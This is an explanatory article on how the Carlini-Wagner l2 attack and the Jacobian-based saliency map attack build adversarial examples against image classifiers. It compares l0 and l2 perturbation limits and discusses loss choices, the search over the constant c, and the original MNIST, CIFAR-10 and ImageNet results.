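# The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack: how norm-based attacks test image classifiers

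## What may an attacker change under an l0 limit, and what under an l2 limit?

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) alter an image so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. Researchers use them to measure how large an alteration must be before an image classifier fails. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced JSMA, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks, one for each of three measures of distance. The l2 attack keeps the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one small. A limit on the number of changed pixels (l0) and a limit on straight-line distance (l2) permit very different alterations.

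### Classifiers and the people who attack them

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each image is grey-scale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network turns this list into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With three classes and logits of 8, 5 and 1, the softmax gives roughly 0.952, 0.047 and 0.001, which people read as probabilities. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit because the softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

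The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. In the example, the margin is 3 if the first class is the true class. An attacker wants to push it below zero.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that surprisingly small changes to an input can make a classifier mislabel it. An input that someone has altered slightly to cause such an error is an adversarial example. In one of their examples, which Papernot and colleagues retell, a small perturbation to a picture of a vehicle led a network to label it an ostrich.

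An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular label chosen beforehand, such as making the network read a 4 as a 9. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest targeted change is at least as large as the smallest untargeted change, and distances from the two settings should not be compared directly. Papernot et al. and Carlini and Wagner both ran targeted attacks. For each attack, Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. The easiest-target figure is in effect an untargeted result, but getting it requires running the attack once for every wrong class.

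Both attacks also assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. The attacker uses these to compute gradients, which give the rate at which each score changes as a given pixel gets brighter. The attacker does not need the training data. Few outsiders have a company's weights, but Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption by pointing out that someone who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack it, and apply the results to the original.

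### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ for the list of changes, with one entry per pixel. The l0 and l2 distances belong to a family of measures, and two others from the same family turn up constantly in the literature:

- l0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- l1 is the sum of their absolute values.
- l2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary Euclidean length.
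- l-infinity is the largest absolute value among them.

Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm. If an attacker doubles every change, a true norm doubles too, but the number of changed pixels stays the same. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) call it a pseudo-norm and note that finding the smallest l0 change is NP-hard, so practical attacks have to approximate.

One attacker might shift every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.05, while another flips 32 pixels from black to white and leaves the rest alone. Papernot and colleagues report that JSMA's successful attacks on MNIST change 32 pixels on average, about 4% of the image, and set each chosen pixel to 1.

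| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.05 | 784 | 39.2 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 32 pixels from 0 to 1 | 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |

The faint shift is more than twenty times as large as the flips when measured by l0, but a quarter of their size when measured by l2. A limit of 32 changed pixels therefore allows the flips and forbids the faint shift, while an l2 limit of 1.4 allows the faint shift and forbids the flips.

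Changing k pixels by the same amount a gives an l2 distance of a times the square root of k. An attacker with an l2 limit of 1.4 can therefore shift 784 pixels by 0.05, 196 pixels by 0.1, 49 pixels by 0.2, or 4 pixels by 0.7. The limit allows one complete flip from black to white, which has length 1, but not two, which have length 1.414. Concentrated changes use up more of the limit than spread-out changes with the same total, because the l2 distance squares each pixel's change. Moving one pixel by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared length, while moving 25 pixels by 0.02 each adds only 0.01. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) describes l0 attacks as perturbing a few pixels strongly, l-infinity attacks as perturbing all pixels slightly, and l1 and l2 attacks as a mix of both.

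An l0 limit does not restrict how much each pixel changes. Each pixel only has to keep a valid brightness between 0 and 1, and l0 attacks tend to push pixels to the ends of that range, as JSMA does when it sets a pixel to 1. The resulting changes are easy to see. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) criticises l0 attacks in general because the altered pixels usually have a completely different colour from their surroundings. It therefore adds a second limit on how far each pixel may move, which is stricter than using l0 alone.

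An l2 distance also depends on the image's size and brightness scale. A shift of 0.05 in every value comes to 1.4 on an MNIST digit, about 2.8 on a 32 by 32 colour image and 19.4 on a 224 by 224 one. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, these distances would be 255 times larger. All l2 distances given here are on the 0-to-1 scale, which Carlini and Wagner use.

### Counting pixels or colour channels

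In a grey-scale image, each pixel is a single number, so the l0 count is unambiguous. A colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 channel values. If an attacker turns one black pixel white, the l0 distance is 1 when counted by pixels and 3 when counted by channels. The l2 distance is the same either way, because it is calculated from the sum of the squares of all the channel changes.

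Papers measure l0 changes by counting either pixels or colour channels. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs. JSMA counts each channel separately. Carlini and Wagner did not regard that as a meaningful threat model, but they scored attacks under both rules when they compared their own with JSMA. Cinà and colleagues count channels.

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) treat counting pixels and counting channel values as separate threat models that are "not directly comparable". They used a random-search method, limited to 24 changes, to attack a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist l2 perturbations. The network still classified 14.3% of images correctly when the limit was 24 pixels, and 36.6% when it was 24 channel values. A second network, trained against l1 perturbations, kept 19.0% by pixels and 61.7% by channel values. The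 gap between the two networks was therefore about five points when counting pixels and about 25 when counting channel values. An l0 result on colour images is of little use unless it states which unit it counts.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

Once the norm is chosen, a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label, while a fixed-budget attack looks for any δ within a set limit ε that does so. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack is a minimum-norm attack. JSMA is roughly one too, because it changes more pixels until the label flips or it reaches a cap on their number.

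The best-known fixed-budget method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). PGD uses a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. It starts from a random point inside the permitted region around the image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD projects the image back into it, then repeats the process from the new image. Projecting means trimming each pixel's change to at most ε under an l-infinity limit, or shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε under an l2 limit.

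Mądry and colleagues used PGD to build a defence as well. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. Formally, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, x the image and y its true label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The developer has to fix the set of permitted δ in advance, and with it a norm and a budget. Mądry and colleagues chose l-infinity, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. Whether the protection extends to other norms is a separate matter.

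The natural score for a fixed-budget attack is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still labels correctly after an attack within a stated norm and budget. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and had a robust accuracy of 89.3% against their strongest attack. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

Minimum-norm attacks produce a distance for each image, and authors often report the mean, which doesn't show how the distances vary. A classifier that fails on every image at an l2 distance of 1.5 has the same mean as one that fails on half its images at 0.5 and the other half at 2.5. But at a budget of 1, the first has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%, while at a budget of 2 they have 0% and 50%. For this reason Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for plotting robust accuracy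 against every budget. A minimum-norm attack supplies the whole curve in one run, because robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. The curves of real defences also cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved the l2 budget away from the usual reference value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

A mean also depends on how failures are counted. Papernot and colleagues report that JSMA changed an average of 4.02% of pixels over its successes and 4.44% over all attempts, with each failure counted at the cap. When an attack sometimes fails, Carlini and Wagner also average over its successes. An attack that fails on the hard images can therefore score better on this measure than one that succeeds on them. Cinà and colleagues avoid the problem by recording each failure as an infinite distance and reporting the median.

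### A successful attack gives an upper bound

If an attack finds an adversarial example at an l2 distance of 2, the smallest distance for that image is at most 2, but it could be 0.5 if the attack searched badly. Every distance that an attack reports is an upper bound on the true minimum, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real one. A lower bound on the minimum distance requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within that distance, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but substantially harder.

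The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues show how search effort affects an attack's success when the network, norm and budget stay the same. The network labelled 93.2% of digits correctly under PGD with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack differ in both search effort and norm, so a gap between their results does not by itself show which difference is responsible.

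### Which attackers the norms describe

An l0 limit roughly fits an attacker who can change only a few parts of the input but can alter them by any amount. The usual example is stickers on a road sign. Papernot and colleagues also considered malware, reasoning that a program file is harder to alter than an image, so an attack that changes few features is more practical. Croce and colleagues add text, where the attacker can replace only a limited number of words. An l2 limit fits an attacker who controls the digital file and adds faint noise across the whole image while trying to avoid notice. Carlini and Wagner found almost all of their l2-altered digits visually indistinguishable from the originals.

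Both limits match real attacks only loosely. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video heavily because his viewers will accept it. A vandal can knock over a stop sign. Malware authors can rewrite their entire program and have no reason to change only a few features. Gilmer and colleagues did accept the l0 limit in some earlier work on spam, where the researchers had given a realistic justification for it.

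The norms also don't match human sight very well. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they "pass no judgement" on which distance metric is optimal, and they used their three largely because earlier work had. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in all three norms.

Papernot and colleagues tested 349 participants on an online work platform. Participants correctly labelled 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits in which JSMA had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels. Above that level, they labelled 71% correctly. Papernot and colleagues conclude that humans cannot perceive the perturbation, but the experiment can't support that claim. Participants were asked whether they saw a digit and which one, and a person can answer both questions correctly while noticing a few dozen stray white dots.

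## How does the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack find a small perturbation?

The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack starts from an image x and a target label t, and looks for the shortest change δ that makes the network output t. As a constrained problem, the task is to

minimise ‖δ‖² such that the network labels x + δ as t, and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

where ‖δ‖ is the l2 length of the change. The shortest δ also has the smallest square, so squaring the length does not alter the answer, and the square is easier to differentiate.

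The condition on the label causes trouble for any method that follows gradients. If an attacker brightens one pixel slightly, the label almost always stays the same, so its gradient is zero and gives no hint of which way to go. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a loss f, which is positive while the network outputs some other label and falls to zero or below once the target catches up. They then

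minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily f counts against distance. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind in 2013, with cross-entropy as the loss. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but chose a different loss:

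f(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i other than t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here x′ is the altered image and Z(x′)ᵢ is its logit for class i. The difference inside the brackets is how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit of any other class. The parameter κ (kappa), which is zero or more, sets how far the target's logit must exceed all the others before the loss stops falling. Carlini and Wagner normally set it to 0. For an untargeted attack, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives the matching formula, which replaces that difference with the margin.

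Without the floor at −κ, the search could keep lowering f by moving farther from the original even after the label had flipped. With κ at 0, f stays at zero once the target label has the highest score. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that only the distance term is then left to reduce. The search therefore moves the image back towards the original until it reaches the boundary between the two labels.

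### One step by hand

In the earlier example, three classes have logits 8, 5 and 1, and the first class is the true one. If the attacker targets the second class and κ is 0, then f = 8 − 5 = 3, while targeting the third class would give f = 8 − 1 = 7.

Suppose that only two pixels matter, and that brightening them by a and b reduces the gap between the first two logits to 3 − 4a − 3b. Until the gap closes, the attack minimises

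a² + b² + c · (3 − 4a − 3b)

Both a and b start at 0, where the distance term has no slope, so the loss alone determines the first step. With c = 0.24 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises a by 0.1 × 0.24 × 4 = 0.096 and b by 0.1 × 0.24 × 3 = 0.072. The gap falls from 3 to 2.4 (the logits might now be 7.7, 5.3 and 1), and the l2 distance rises from 0 to 0.12. On the next step the distance term slightly offsets the loss, so the pixels move less. The steps keep shrinking until the two terms balance at a = 0.48 and b = 0.36, where the distance is 0.6 and the gap is zero.

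A smaller c makes the search stop before the label changes. With c = 0.1, the terms balance at a = 0.2 and b = 0.15, where the gap is still 1.75. In this example, every c below 0.24 fails to change the label.

Every c above 0.24 has the same best solution, 0.48 and 0.36, because going further would add distance without lowering f. But a large c makes that solution harder to find. With c = 10, the same first step would raise the two pixels by 4 and 3, far outside the valid range. A real network's logits also curve, and Carlini and Wagner found that a large c makes the first steps "overly-greedy", meaning that they follow the steepest decrease in f regardless of distance and may reach the boundary at a more distant point.

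A higher κ produces a more confident error at a greater distance. Raising κ to 2 makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by 2. This requires a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, a distance of 1 instead of 0.6, and c must be at least 0.4. If the two logits move by equal amounts, they end at 5.5 and 7.5 instead of tying at 6.5, and the target's probability is about 88% instead of just under 50%.

### Why the change spreads over many pixels

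The attacker in this example could have raised only the first pixel, by 0.75. That would have changed one pixel instead of two, but the l2 distance would have been 0.75 instead of 0.6.

Because the l2 distance squares each pixel's change, altering a new pixel, even one with less influence on the logits, increases the distance less than changing an already altered pixel further. When the gap is linear, the shortest solution changes each pixel in proportion to its influence, so a and b change in the ratio 4 to 3. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit had equal influence, spreading the change over all of them would give an l2 distance 28 times smaller than putting it all on one, assuming one pixel could change that much.

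In real images, some pixels affect the classifier's output more than others, and a black pixel cannot get darker, so the changes cluster to some extent. But the objective gives no reward for leaving a pixel exactly as it was, so the l0 count (the number of changed pixels) can be very high even when the l2 distance is close to the minimum. Carlini and Wagner wrote a separate l0 attack that runs the l2 attack repeatedly and freezes pixels between runs.

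### Keeping pixels valid

Nothing in the worked example stops a or b from leaving the valid range. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing it:

- Clipping after each step sets any pixel above 1 back to 1 and any pixel below 0 back to 0. This can confuse optimisers with momentum, which carry over movement from earlier steps and do not account for the clipping.
- Clipping inside the loss lets the search variable leave the range but gives f a clipped copy of the image. If the variable for a pixel reaches 1.3, small changes to it make no difference to the clipped image. The gradient of f there is zero, and the search can get stuck.
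- A change of variables writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w instead. The function tanh always returns a value between −1 and 1, so the pixel is valid whatever w is. A w of 0 gives a brightness of 0.5, a w of 1.1 gives 0.9, and a w of 2.3 gives 0.99.

The l2 attack uses the change of variables, which lets it work with any optimiser. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, and most of an MNIST digit is pure black. Implementations therefore shrink the brightness range very slightly before converting it. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library of attacks and defences, includes a constant for this purpose. In *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), the program for the attack, a black pixel starts at a w of about −7.6. Brightening it to 0.01 means moving w to −2.3, more than twice as far as w must then move to reach mid-grey. The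 search can therefore start slowly for black pixels.

The attack uses the optimiser Adam, a variant of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each variable. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam reached them much faster.

### Why the loss uses logits

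The attacker wants the target class's probability to overtake the others, but a loss on probabilities is hard to use because no single value of c, the constant that weights this loss against the size of the perturbation, suits the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner traced straight lines from original images to their adversarial examples, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns this near-linear change into an S-shaped curve, so the target's probability barely changes near the original image and changes steeply near the decision boundary. If the true class's logit is 14 higher than the target's, the target's probability is roughly one in a million, and the slope of that probability is about as small.

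For one loss on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. The loss pushes the image with a force of c times this slope, and the squared distance pulls it back with a force of twice the distance. Holding the image even 0.1 away from the original would take a c of about 200,000. Near the boundary, the same c would push with a force of 100,000, against a pull of only 3 at a distance of 1.5. The distance term would then have almost no effect at the stage where it should steer the search toward a nearby boundary point. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, one loss on probabilities required an average c of about a million.

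The difference between two logits falls at a fairly steady rate along the path, so a value of c large enough to start the search is still reasonable at the end.

Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, and an untargeted attack tries to raise it for the true label. Carlini and Wagner point out that gradient descent can therefore keep improving its score by moving farther from the original image, so it ends with distant examples that fool the network very strongly. Rony and colleagues add that the true class often starts with a probability very close to 1, so its cross-entropy begins near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. The size of the gradient changes too, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

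### Seven losses compared

To choose a loss, Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates with each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid. They ran each combination on 1,000 random cases, with 20 search steps over c and 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. The losses ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they reported only the MNIST results. The table gives the mean l2 distance for random targets, with the success rate in brackets. A hinge loss is zero whenever the target class scores highest, and a soft hinge is a smooth version of it.

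| Loss | Change of variables | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Hinge on probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Soft hinge on probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Probability with a cut-off at 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
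| Hinge on logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Soft hinge on logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The l2 attack uses the hinge on logits, with κ added, as its loss. The attack always succeeded with this loss, and no other loss that always succeeded gave a shorter mean distance under the same pixel method. The hinge on probabilities has a shorter mean distance in the first column, 3.22 against 3.47, but only because the mean leaves out the 56% of cases in which that attack failed.

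Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst losses and call cross-entropy the worst, but their table supports this only loosely. Cross-entropy never failed, and its distances were about 20% to 27% longer than those of the hinge on logits. The hinges on probabilities did much worse, producing distances more than four times as long when the attack clipped pixels after each step, and still failing in a quarter of cases. The table is more useful for ranking the losses than for judging the network, because elsewhere in the paper the l2 attack reaches a mean distance of 1.76 on MNIST for random targets, about half the figure in the table.

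A loss based on the logarithm of probability did nearly as well as the two losses based on logits. Its untargeted form is −log(2 − 2F), where F is the true class's probability. With logits of 8, 5 and 1, the other classes have a combined probability of 0.048, and minus the natural logarithm of 0.048 is 3.03, close to the margin of 3. The logarithm undoes most of the softmax's effect. A loss computed from probabilities can therefore work well, as long as its slope stays steady along the path.

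The method of keeping pixels valid mattered much less for the good losses. For the hinge loss on logits, clipping after each step worked slightly better than the change of variables.

### Searching for c

The right c depends on the image. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that produces an adversarial example. In 70% of cases, this choice gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c achieved, and in 98% of cases the distance was within 30%.

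Carlini's program starts at c = 0.001 and runs 10,000 iterations of Adam. If the attack fails, the program multiplies c by 10 and starts again. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. In the two-pixel example, where c must be at least 0.24, the program would try 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which fail, and then 1, which works. It would then try 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.241, for a total of nine values, the program's default. It keeps the closest adversarial example from any iteration across all values of c, so a poor final value doesn't worsen the result.

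Fixing c in advance saves most of this work, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests doing so to speed up the attack. This shortcut is risky when testing a defence. Rony and colleagues found that adversarially trained models often need a higher c than ordinary ones, so a value chosen on an ordinary model may be too small for the defended one. The attack will then fail on images for which adversarial examples exist.

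### Rounding and the use of kappa

The search treats brightness as a continuous number, but an image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner therefore round each result to the nearest value the file can store after the search ends.

Rounding shifts a value by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. If the attack has altered all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, these shifts can amount to an l2 distance of 0.11, though about 0.06 is more typical. That is not negligible, since the attack's mean distance on that dataset is only 0.33 for random targets. Rounding matters more when κ is 0, because the search then ends right at the boundary, where a slight further change can change the label, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. When rounding spoils an example, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time among the permitted levels until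 the attack works again. They report that this repair never failed, and they count successes only after rounding.

A higher κ allows for such errors, but it is mainly used to make adversarial examples that also fool a different network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data, attacked one, and tested the resulting examples on the other. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Because κ is measured in logits, a value of 20 may not be an equally strict requirement on a network whose logits are ten times larger.

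### Local minima

Depending on where it starts, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum instead of the global one. The attack may then return a valid adversarial example even though one closer to the original image lies in another direction.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the attack loses in this way. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Such proofs are slow, so they trained an MNIST network with only 72 hidden neurons and attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels. Reluplex handled l1 and l-infinity distances, so they adapted the attack to those norms and did not test l2.

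Under l-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained version. In both sets, the true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the distance the attack found. Under l1, the average difference was 6.3% over 64 finished cases on the adversarially trained network. The attack was close to the minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the closest adversarial example. These figures cover only the cases that Reluplex could finish on a tiny network. The gap under l2 on a large network could be smaller or larger.

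Carlini and Wagner propose restarting the search from several random points near the original image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. In an early version of their paper, they report that this reduced the distance to the adversarial example by 12% on average. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found that random starts did not help significantly on their small network, although a small first step in the right direction did. Carlini's program has no random restarts. Of two researchers who both report using "the Carlini-Wagner attack", one may therefore have searched more thoroughly than the other, even if they used the same step size and number of iterations.

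### What the attack costs

With its default settings, Carlini's program runs up to 90,000 iterations for each image and target, and each iteration runs the image through the network and computes a gradient. Most of these iterations improve the result little. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time, but they ran all 10,000 for completeness.

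Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours, or about two minutes per image, to run the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their own l2 attack took less than ten minutes for all 1,000. They consider the Carlini-Wagner attack too slow to be practical for adversarial training.

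## How does the Jacobian-based saliency map attack choose its pixels?

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) estimates how each pixel affects the score of each class and uses those estimates to pick two pixels. It sets both to full brightness, then looks for the next two. The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack instead adjusts all the pixels together and refines the result over thousands of steps.

### The Jacobian

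The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each pixel affects each class's score. Its entry for pixel i and class j is the derivative, or slope, of class j's score with respect to pixel i. For a network that reads 784 pixels and produces ten scores, the matrix has 7,840 entries.

Papernot and colleagues call this matrix the forward derivative because they compute it from the input towards the output. They differentiate the first layer with respect to the pixels, use the chain rule to get the second layer's derivatives from the first layer's, and continue to the last layer. JSMA uses derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels, whereas training a network uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

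"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" demonstrates the use of derivatives on a tiny network with two inputs, trained to compute a logical AND, so its output should be near 1 only if both inputs are. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative is very large in this narrow band and small when either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find the inputs that are easiest to exploit.

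### Scoring pixels and pairs

A useful pixel is one that raises the target class's score and lowers the other classes' scores when it gets brighter. Let aᵢ be the derivative of the target's score with respect to pixel i, and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other scores. The saliency map for raising pixels is

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise

An attacker can also darken pixels. The saliency map for lowering them reverses both conditions:

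S(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0, and |aᵢ| × bᵢ otherwise

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs instead. For pixels p and q, they add the derivatives to get α = aₚ + a_q and β = bₚ + b_q. When raising pixels, they choose the pair with the largest −α × β among pairs with α > 0 and β < 0.

In the paper's example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes. It fails because increasing it would slightly raise the other classes' total output. A second pixel has values of −0.5 and −6, and fails because increasing it would slightly lower the target output. Together they pass because each pixel's large derivative outweighs the other's small one, giving α = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and β = 0.1 − 6 = −5.9. The pair's score is 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

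Because the saliency score is a product, both parts have to be substantial for a pair of pixels to score well. A pair that raises the target class's output by 10 and leaves the other classes unchanged has a saliency score of zero, even though changing it would bring the target closer to being the top class.

An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Searching groups of three would allow more combinations to meet the saliency map's conditions, but there are about 80 million such groups.

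### How a run proceeds

The version that raises pixels repeats four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and pick the best.
3. Set both pixels to 1 and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs the target label, the attack has reached its pixel limit, or no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

In their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues let the attack change at most 14.5% of the pixels. JSMA changes two pixels per round, so this limit allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

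The attack recomputes the Jacobian every round, so later choices account for earlier changes, but it never reverses a choice. Papernot and colleagues describe it as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". If the first pair becomes unnecessary once five other pairs are white, JSMA still leaves it white, and the l0 distance is two higher than it needs to be. The attack also can't swap a good first pair for one that would work better combined with later pixels. Carlini and Wagner contrast JSMA, which grows a set of changed pixels from nothing, with their own l0 attack, which starts with every pixel and shrinks the set.

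The step size, θ, is adjustable. At θ = 1, every chosen pixel turns white in one step. With a smaller θ, a pixel stays in the search until it reaches 0 or 1, so the attack can choose it several times. Papernot and colleagues used θ = 1 because smaller steps increased the number of pixels changed.

### The original results on MNIST

The classifier in these experiments was a version of LeNet, an early network design for reading handwritten digits. Papernot and colleagues began with ten images, one of each digit, and tried to make the classifier read each image as each of the nine other digits, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded, whether the attack raised or lowered pixel values.

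They then ran the version that raises pixel values on 30,000 images, taking 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. With nine targets per image, this made 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average. Success rates for the three sets ranged from 97.05% to 97.19%, so images that the network had seen in training were no harder to attack. Each attempt took less than a second. Increasing the limit on changed pixels above 14.5% barely improved the success rate.

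Lowering pixels worked much less well on a larger sample, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise a digit. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. Successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average, slightly fewer than when raising pixels, but this average excludes the roughly one third of attempts that failed.

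The hardest digits for the attack to produce were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. This makes sense because the attack can only add white, and a 1 contains little of it. In the hard cases, the attack had to change more pixels to move the image out of its original class, but then needed about the same number as in the easy cases to reach the target.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to predict this difficulty without running the whole attack. Their "adversarial distance" is 1 minus the share of pixel pairs with a score above zero in the first round, so it is 0.7 if 30% of pairs pass. Its average for each combination of original digit and target followed a pattern similar to the measured difficulty. However, it doesn't measure how much each pair would help.

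The limit of 112 pixels matches the 14.29% threshold from the human recognition study. In another part of that study, 203 participants saw digits altered with different step sizes. They recognised the digits about as well as unaltered ones when each chosen pixel had changed by no more than 0.7, and recognised about 90% of the digits when the change was 1. Grey dots therefore interfere less with reading than white ones, although the attack needs more of them. Summing the squared differences between neighbouring pixels could also detect the changes, because the total was always higher for altered digits than for unaltered ones. Papernot and colleagues did not assume this would hold for other kinds of data.

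### Logits or probabilities

The scores in the Jacobian can be logits or softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues originally used logits because the softmax produces extreme derivatives that made the saliency map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner call this version JSMA-Z and the version that uses probabilities JSMA-F. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA-F when they later tested a defence of their own.

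These names can cause confusion because Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, put a plus sign before the letter for raising pixel values and a minus sign for lowering them. Their "JSMA+F" and "JSMA-F" are therefore the probability versions that raise and lower pixel values, respectively.

JSMA-F uses probabilities, which always sum to 1, so any increase in the target's probability equals the total decrease in the others. β is therefore exactly −α, and the score is α squared. Any pixel that raises the target's probability meets both conditions by itself, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives. Pairing a pixel that fails a condition with one that makes up for it matters only in JSMA-Z, which uses logits, because logits do not have to sum to a fixed number.

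### The cost of searching pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the input size. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of channel values. The ImageNet images that Carlini and Wagner used have 268,203 values each, and they estimated that searching all pairs would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per round. They could not run JSMA at that size, and its success rate fell sharply when they removed the search over pairs, so they recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

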